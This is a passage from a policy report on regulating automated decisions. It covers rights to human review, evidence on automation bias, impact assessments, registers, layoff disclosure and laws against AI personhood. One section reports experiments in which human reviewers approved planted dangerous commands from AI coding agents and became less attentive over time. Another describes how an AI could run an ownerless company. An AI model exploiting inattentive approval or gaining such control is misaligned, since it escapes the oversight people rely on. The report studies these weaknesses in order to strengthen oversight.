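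Employers also don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal when they use software only to assess job applicants, or to assign work and set pay, provided that the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules don't cover government agencies, which make many of the decisions people can least avoid.

A business can avoid all of this by involving a human, but the regulations require that person to know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. That is more demanding than SB 947's duty to corroborate.

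### Quebec and Brazil

Quebec does not generally prohibit fully automated decisions. Since September 2023, a business there that makes a decision entirely by automated means must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. The person can then ask which data it used and the main reasons for the decision, and can present their case to an employee in a position to review it. They do not have to show that the decision significantly affects them, and according to an analysis on Mondaq, Quebec's legislators did not adopt the GDPR's exceptions. More people therefore get notice than under the GDPR, but the employee does not have to change the decision.

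Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions that affect their interests. The version Congress passed in 2018 required a human reviewer. The government removed that requirement, Congress tried to restore it, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the attempt in 2019. A company can therefore arguably use software to review a decision its software made. That may correct wrong data, but it won't help a person whose circumstances the system was never designed to consider.

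| Law | Automation of significant decisions | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest |
| UK act of 2025 | Allowed, except for most uses of sensitive data | The same |
| California's privacy rules | Allowed after notice | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exemptions |
| Quebec | Allowed with notice | Reasons, and a chance to persuade an employee |
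| Brazil | Allowed | A review, not necessarily by a human |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not restricted by this article | An explanation only |

### How often people use these rights

There seems to be no EU-wide count of how many people invoke Article 22 or how often they win. Few cases are known, and they move slowly. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for failing to explain why its software had rejected a credit card application, and Hamburg's fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for a similar failure. Both fines were modest compared with the GDPR's maximum for such violations, which is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

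American health insurance provides better figures, though they cover denials by people as well as by software. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that private Medicare plans, which insure mainly older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals and won, at least partly, in 81.7 percent of those appeals. Nobody appealed the other refusals, about 2.8 million. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so those who didn't would probably have won less often, but many of them could surely have won.

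An insurer in this position has little reason to fix a system that refuses too much, because reversing one refusal costs less than approving the nine claims that nobody appealed. AI might change this by making appeals easier to write. If everyone had an assistant that drafted an appeal within a minute, a right that few people use could start to constrain firms. Firms would then probably use software to answer the appeals and lobby legislators to limit them.

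### Individual rights and collective influence

The main argument against relying on these rights is that they protect individuals without giving people any say over how institutions use AI. CK could demand to know why Dun & Bradstreet had rated her badly, but she had no say in whether phone companies should score their customers or what the score should measure. A successful objection usually changes only the objector's own case, so a firm can respect every objection it receives and still hand nearly all of its decisions to software.

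Supporters reply that contested cases set precedents, and the two CJEU rulings support this claim. OQ's complaint changed the legal position of credit agencies across the EU, and CK's ended Austria's broad exemption for trade secrets. Courts throughout the EU must follow both interpretations. A person who pursues a complaint can thus gain more influence over an industry than she would have as a voter or customer.

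But precedents mostly determine how firms may automate, and legislators can reverse them. The CJEU's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition survived the Omnibus negotiations, at least until April, because regulators and governments defended it. Judges also have to wait for cases to reach them. When an algorithm set exam grades in England in August 2020, almost 40 percent of A-level results were lower than the teachers' assessments. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm four days after the results were published. The students could act together because they all got their grades on the same day and knew an algorithm had set them. People rejected by a lender's software rarely find out about each other.

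Organizations can close some of that gap. Drivers for Uber and Ola, backed by their union, used their individual rights of access to learn how the companies' software matched, rated and paid them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose much of this information, as *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* recounts. The court also found that the human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Another Amsterdam court later held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with the disclosure order. A union can combine the information many drivers obtain this way and use it in negotiations.

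The Omnibus could make this harder even if Article 22 survives. The Commission's version would let companies resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those of the drivers, and concluded that workers would have found it harder to prove abuse. Under the member states' narrower version, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company would have to show that the requester had an "abusive intention", for example by sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A company might still try that argument against a union campaign in which hundreds of drivers send the same form.

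## Whether human reviewers change automated decisions

Reserving a decision for a human reviewer, or allowing appeals to one, does little good unless the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the software and is usually right to do so. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers do this is discouraging.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American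 judges did overrule software that advises on pretrial release, but often to detain defendants it had advised releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments resemble human review fairly closely.

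Whether people using AI did better than either alone depended heavily on which was better at the task. In experiments with the same design, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. If so, human review adds the least accuracy where AI is strongest. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so they may overstate how much reviewers add today.

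### Correcting errors and creating them

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 15 of the errors (30 percent) but wrongly overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions (2 percent), the number of errors rises from 50 to 54. To avoid this increase, the reviewer would have to correct at least 19 of the software's errors (38 percent) or wrongly overturn no more than 15 correct decisions.

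*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as signal detection, a task like watching a radar screen, where false alarms matter as well as missed targets. False alarms matter more as the software improves, because it leaves fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil. The same reviewer would have these effects on better and worse systems:

| Errors per 1,000 cases before review | Fixed | Created | Errors after review |
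|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

In the last row, even a reviewer who caught every error would make things worse overall.

A total count gives every error the same weight, though some errors are often worse than others. If the 1,000 cases are refusals of medical treatment, review gets care for 15 patients whom the insurer wrongly refused and makes the insurer pay for 19 treatments it could properly have refused. A legislature could reasonably accept that trade. Requiring a person for refusals but not for approvals, as California does with health insurers, shifts errors in the patient's favor.

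Review can also serve accountability, meaning someone can explain the decision, answer for it and change it. A reviewer who makes the results slightly less accurate might still be worth having if she can tell a court why the agency refused a benefit, or can stop a policy she recognizes as unlawful. A reviewer who only signs the software's output does not improve accuracy or provide accountability.

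Such a signature can even reduce accountability by putting the employee in Elish's "moral crumple zone". Managers typically install software because it outperforms their staff, then have one of those staff check more cases than anyone could examine. When a bad decision comes to light, the employee can be blamed for it because they signed it.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96 percent. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The investigators could have checked more carefully, but they had not chosen to use the system.

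### How often reviewers accept mistakes

Experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. These figures show how readily doctors follow bad advice, but a real product would probably give bad advice less often.

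AI errors can mislead even trained reviewers. In a trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than the others.

Reviewers may also fail to notice bias that runs through many decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. According to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it, so in this study the choice of software affected bias more than human oversight did.

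Other studies found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and most of the studies that found it used online workers who had little reason to check the AI's output. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that the first randomized field trial of such a system (sample size 1,891) found no effect. It also reports that judges in another study followed automated recommendations less over time.

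People also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with the American public and the US Military Academy at West Point. The rate of algorithm aversion, an unwarranted reluctance to rely on a machine, was about 45 percent in both groups. By comparison, 9.0 percent of the public and 3.9 percent of the West Point group followed wrong AI advice. A judge who resists the software isn't necessarily a good reviewer, since she may be rejecting correct answers.

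### Approving the work of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, create a new kind of review because they can ask for permission hundreds of times a day. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the AI company Anthropic ran on its coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

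Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with its own product, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. But its data on real users also suggest inattention. Users approve 97 percent of individual requests, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. People may review better when they make a few substantial choices than when they approve each step.

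*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4 percent in their latest, while comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they could not measure code quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

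Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme often relied on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. If a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then received benefits for six months without a job, averaging would show income of A$1,000 every two weeks all year. The student would seem to have earned wages while claiming benefits. According to Mortgage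 Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the Robodebt scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The commission described the software as fixed business rules that could not depart from defined actions, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A caseworker who asked for payslips could have seen within minutes that the student owed nothing.

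The fault lay in the policy, so a caseworker ordered to apply averaging would have raised the same unlawful debt. Tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in numerous individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts, but officials continued the scheme until 2019. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could look for patterns that a tribunal deciding one case at a time might miss.

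### What makes review work

Laws often rely on training reviewers and helping them understand the software, but the evidence for both is weak. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly improved results. Warnings about a specific case look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians, doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher when they saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a colored rating of each recommendation. Three other AI models produced the ratings, so this safeguard also depends on AI.

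People who review AI agents' actions also need to see what they are approving. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant evidence. Adding a summary of the likely consequences seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, but the estimate was very uncertain, and a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers.

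The number of cases per reviewer may matter more than the time spent on each case. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, but research on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied took longer to respond as they gained experience, probably because their queues had grown, but they commented less.

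The evidence is better for having reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. Green cites two studies in which this improved the decisions that people and software made together, though he doubts that any design can fully fix human oversight. It also takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task.

Reviewers need the power to overrule automated decisions and a reason to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides, which makes it easier to agree with the software. Requiring reasons for both agreeing and overriding would remove that advantage, though staff might then paste in the same sentence every time.

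An employer can test reviewers by planting cases with known errors and blocking those cases before they do harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, along with records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. The tests show whether reviewers are paying attention, but there is less evidence that they make reviewers more attentive.

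Published override rates would let outsiders spot a reviewer who never disagrees, but outsiders could learn little from them about whether the disagreements are right. In the example with 50 errors, the reviewer overturns 34 decisions, and 19 of those reversals are mistakes. A firm under pressure to show independence could overturn more decisions whether or not they were wrong, so regulators would also need to check a sample of the outcomes.

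The EU's data protection supervisor collected many of these ideas in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It suggests a maximum workload per shift, planted anomalies, analysis of every override, and authority to halt a system without reprisal. But the checklist is voluntary and meant for the EU's own institutions. The laws described so far require much less:

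| Feature | Legal requirement |
|---|---|
| Limit on cases, or minimum time per case | None |
| Judgment before seeing the output | None |
| Second, separate reviewer | EU AI Act, for remote biometric matches, with exceptions |
| Authority to overrule | GDPR guidelines, California's privacy rules and the AI Act; SB 947 bars employers from using an output that the reviewer could not corroborate |
| Reward or protection for overruling | None |
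| Planted test cases | None |
| Published override rates | None |

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias. But the organizations that use the systems set reviewers' workloads and decide whether to promote an employee who repeatedly rejects the system's recommendations.

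Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision and to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This gives people influence over whether to automate at all, but it takes time, and approval could become as routine as the reviewers' signatures on automated decisions.

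## Disclosure, registers and impact assessments

Green's proposal assumes that the public can find out which agencies use algorithms and for what, which is usually not possible. Several governments have therefore begun to require organizations to publish, or at least document, what they automate.

Disclosure changes what institutions do only if an organization produces accurate information, someone reads it, and that person can act on it. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window works because an inspector assigns it, customers see it on their way in, and they can eat elsewhere. A job applicant screened by software is in a weaker position, because the employer describes its own software, may post the description where nobody looks, and decides who gets the job. Disclosure is attractive because a firm can keep using the software it describes, so complying puts it at almost no competitive disadvantage.

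### Canada's impact assessments

An impact assessment documents whom an automated system will affect and how, before the system is used. Canada requires federal departments to do one for systems built or bought since April 2020 that make or support administrative decisions, such as those on visas or benefits. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish the result before the system goes live and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

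Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer about 100 questions on the decision, the people it affects and the data. The score depends partly on how long the decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. A department that plans enough safeguards, such as testing its data for bias, can reduce its score by 15 percent. The score then places the system at one of four levels.

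| Level | Score | Likely effects | Final decision | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Minor, brief, reversible | Software may decide | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | Software may decide | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A human | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A human | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

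Higher levels can also require staff training and contingency plans for system failure, as the law firm Osler notes. At level III, the final decision becomes a reserved decision. These requirements follow from the score even if no outsider reads the assessment, which makes the scheme stronger than ordinary disclosure.

The weak point is that departments score themselves. A score of 51 percent instead of 50 means paying people to decide every case, which gives officials a reason to choose answers that keep the score low. Publishing the assessments should discourage this, but only when departments do publish them. In 2024, Canadian researchers counted 303 uses of automated tools across the government, when the public list of assessments had 18 entries. Many of the 303 probably fell outside the directive, so fewer assessments were missing than those figures suggest.

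### Europe's assessments and database

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar study, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. Most private employers don't have to do an assessment, even if they use AI to screen applicants. Before first using a system, the organization must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, how the system could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the organization will do if harm occurs. It must then notify a national regulator.

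Article 27 doesn't require the regulator to approve anything, and no score triggers further duties. A bank could record a serious risk to poorer applicants, describe its complaints procedure, and start using the system, though the AI Act's other rules might still stop it.

The act also sets up a public EU database in which providers register high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them. An authority's entry must summarize its Article 27 assessment, while banks and insurers don't have to publish theirs. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only regulators can see, even though these uses of AI can restrict people's freedom the most.

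Because the high-risk rules were postponed, Article 27 will not apply to listed uses such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027. Registration depends on the same postponed definition of "high-risk", so the database is unlikely to contain many entries before then.

### The Dutch and British registers

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after its tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring algorithm. The register started with about 100 entries and had roughly 1,000 by 2025. Agencies have had no general legal duty to register their algorithms. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that central government organizations were using or testing 433 AI systems, only about 5 percent of which were in the register.

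The United Kingdom told central departments in 2024 that its transparency standard was mandatory, but by January 2025 the public list held only 33 records. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year, and in March 2026 they reported more than in any previous year. The inventory depends on agencies' own reports, according to a City & State (2026) article on a state audit.

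The number of entries in a register is a poor measure of how much a government delegates to algorithms, because a tenfold increase could mean ten times as many algorithms or just more diligent reporting by officials. Registers are more useful to a journalist or lawyer who already suspects a problem and needs the system's name, its purpose and the office responsible.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closer than any other American state to requiring impact assessments from private companies in general. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing decisions, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management program and assess each system annually. After industry criticism, legislators postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced it before it took effect.

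Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Businesses must tell people that they use it, explain an unfavorable decision, and offer human review on request. The law is modeled on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets Americans see and correct their credit files (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

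The new law no longer requires impact assessments or risk-management programs. A rejected rental applicant will be able to learn why the software scored her badly, but landlords won't have to check beforehand whether it rejects most people from her neighborhood. The loss is limited, though, because the old act would have let companies keep their assessments private unless the attorney general asked for them.

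### New York City's hiring audits

The best evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, post a summary online and notify candidates.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is 0.8 of the men's. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a low ratio and keep using the tool.

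For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use the same software and have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

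Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, since a published audit could help someone sue for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that line and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One company told the researchers that the law had led it to stop using such tools for jobs in New York.

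The published audits often can't show whether a tool is fair. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*, and 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would be 0.53. If it had selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. These are extreme cases, but under the least favorable assumption, 70 percent of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8. One audit used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants. Some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address, so readers could not compare the two.

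The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

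The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it refused to create procedures for finding violators nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But so few employers post a notice that the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

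### Too many notices

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, avoids the loophole that let New York employers exempt themselves. It requires employers to notify workers and applicants whenever they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and discharge, however small its role. Failing to notify them violates the state's Human Rights Act. As of December 2025, according to Mondaq, the state had not yet adopted rules on when and how to give notice, and President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

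Notices become less informative as a disclosure rule covers more cases. If nearly every employer uses some AI to sort applications, nearly every job advertisement will carry the same notice, and applicants will skip it. Newsom made a similar complaint about "unfocused notification requirements" when he vetoed SB 7. California already has this problem with Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Many businesses post a warning whether or not they need to, because a sign costs less than a lawsuit.

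This objection is strong against notices that each person has to read and act on alone, but weaker against filings in a public database, where one union researcher or reporter can search thousands of entries for everyone else. Laws can also reserve notices for serious uses, but then someone has to decide which uses are serious. If the employer decides, the result may look like New York's.

### Reporting the replacement of workers

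Newsom signed a more focused notice law, SB 951, on September 30, 2026. California already required employers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff (50 or more employees within 30 days), relocation or closure at sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year. From January 1, 2027, if AI or other automation caused the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must say so at the top of the notice. The employer must also list the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost, the tasks it will automate and the type of technology, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

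Earlier drafts gave workers more ways to use the information. People at larger employers would have been able to bid first for other jobs in the company, and would have been protected from dismissal without good cause during the notice period. Another provision required employers to report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of automation. Legislators removed all of these provisions, but they widened the definition of a layoff caused by automation, which in a June draft covered only layoffs that automation caused entirely (Reuters, 2026).

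Dropping the report on hiring leaves a large gap. A company can shrink a department for years by not replacing people who leave, without ever filing a notice. It also doesn't have to file one if it lays off 49 people at a time or ends contracts with freelancers. The state must report to legislators by January 2028 on AI's effects on hiring, but that will be a single study based on whatever data the state can find.

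Employers also choose what cause to report. New York State added an automation checkbox to its layoff notices in March 2025, and reportedly none of the roughly 160 companies that filed notices in about the first year ticked it. Some may have been honest, since falling sales, a reorganization and new software can all contribute to the same layoff. But companies can expect bad press if they admit to replacing people, and they can avoid it by writing "restructuring". Executives may also exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, so reports could overstate or understate it.

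A federal bill would fill some of these gaps. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large companies and federal agencies report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. The Labor Department would publish the results. Employers would still decide for themselves whether AI was the cause, but the figures would cover every state and include jobs replaced through hiring freezes.

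### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among their responses to gradual disempowerment, because a loss of influence that happens in small steps is easy to miss. Job data help, since workers whom employers no longer need have less bargaining power. But people can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. If a welfare office kept all its caseworkers but they approved whatever the software proposed, layoff notices would not reveal the change.

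The registers would need different entries to measure this. For each system, an agency could report how many decisions the system made or recommended, how often staff changed the result, and whether the agency could still do the work with the system switched off. Many agencies could take the first two figures from their own logs. The third would require an occasional trial, which would cost more but would show whether officials could still reverse the delegation.

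Such figures would be easy to ignore unless they had consequences, as a high score does in Canada. For instance, a legislature could require a public vote to continue any program in which staff changed fewer than one in a thousand of the software's refusals. As with any override rate, an independent reviewer would also have to check a sample of the cases.

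## Limits on AI owning property, making contracts and running companies

Notices, reviews and registers all rely on a person, or a company run by people, being responsible for the software. This would no longer be true if AI systems owned property, signed contracts or ran companies themselves. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership of assets among the direct limits on AI influence, because money can buy lobbying and advertising regardless of who holds it. Four US states have passed laws to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood, while Delaware is considering a new kind of company managed by an AI.

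### How AI can do business without being a person

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and suing. Human beings are natural persons. Corporations, cities and, for some purposes, ships are juristic persons, meaning that legislatures or courts found it useful to treat each as a single party. A legal person doesn't need to have feelings. A bakery company, for example, can own an oven and owe money for flour.

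Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, contrasts two theories of personhood. On the orthodox theory, anything that holds legal rights or duties is a person. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties. The bundle theory is more useful for AI because under it a legislature could let an AI system sign contracts without letting it own land or vote.

Liebman found no court or government that had recognized an AI as a person, with one doubtful exception. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that a robot called Sophia had become a citizen, but it never published any document to prove it.

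AI doesn't need legal personhood to do business. If someone gives an AI agent access to a bank account and the agent buys shoes, the law treats the purchase as that person's. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognizes contracts that software makes even when no person reviews them.

A limited liability company (LLC) can write most of its own internal rules, so its owner could commit it to follow whatever an AI system decides. The owner would still own the company, but the AI would choose what to sell and whom to pay. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that the last owner could then leave, leaving the AI in control of a company with no owner. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. John Nay, who now runs the legal software company Norm AI, co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that several states' laws do not clearly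 stop an AI from running a company, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

### Four state laws against AI personhood

Idaho acted first, passing H 720, which the governor signed on March 31, 2022, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). The law took effect that July. Liebman traces it to a similar bill, H 647, but that bill died in February 2022, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022).

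Utah's more detailed version, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), provides that "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of 11 categories. AI is listed first, and the others include land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The list reflects the origin of these laws, which were mostly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers.

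| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | H 720 (2022) | Prohibits granting personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 (2023) | Excludes AI from "person" in the state code |
| Utah | Section 63G-32-102 (2024) | Prohibits government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood |
| Tennessee | SB 837 (2026) | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from "person" in the state code |

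Four states have excluded AI from personhood, Idaho and Utah by prohibition and North Dakota and Tennessee by definition. Some published counts are lower. Liebman counts only Idaho and Utah because North Dakota's legislators replaced an outright ban with a definition. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counts three states and lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) shows that its companion bill became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026.

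None of the four laws stops an AI from running a company. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* preserves the legal status of companies the state already recognized. The North Dakota Century Code excludes AI from its definition of "person" but includes organizations, including LLCs and "any legal or commercial entity". An LLC is therefore still a legal person in North Dakota even if it does whatever an AI recommends.

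Sponsors of Tennessee's bill cited AI chief executives and chatbots on election ballots as reasons for it, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But the law only changes a definition, so it keeps AI out of an office only where another statute requires the holder to be a person.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that laws denying AI legal personhood mainly keep judges from recognizing AI as a person on their own initiative. Animal rights supporters have challenged Utah's law, arguing that it takes a judicial question away from the courts, and the case is pending.

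Critics also object that the laws have no expiry date, although AI will change a great deal. The Regulatory Review suggests a clause requiring legislators to renew the ban after ten years. This would be sensible, but a mistaken grant of property rights to AI systems would be harder to undo than a mistaken ban. A legislature can repeal a ban in one session, but to revoke property rights it would have to take assets from owners who can hire lawyers and fund campaigns.

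### Ohio's broader bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* lists the powers it would deny to AI systems instead of relying on the word "personhood". An AI system could not marry or own real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets, and any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager of a company would be void. The bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient", a scientific claim that a vote cannot establish.

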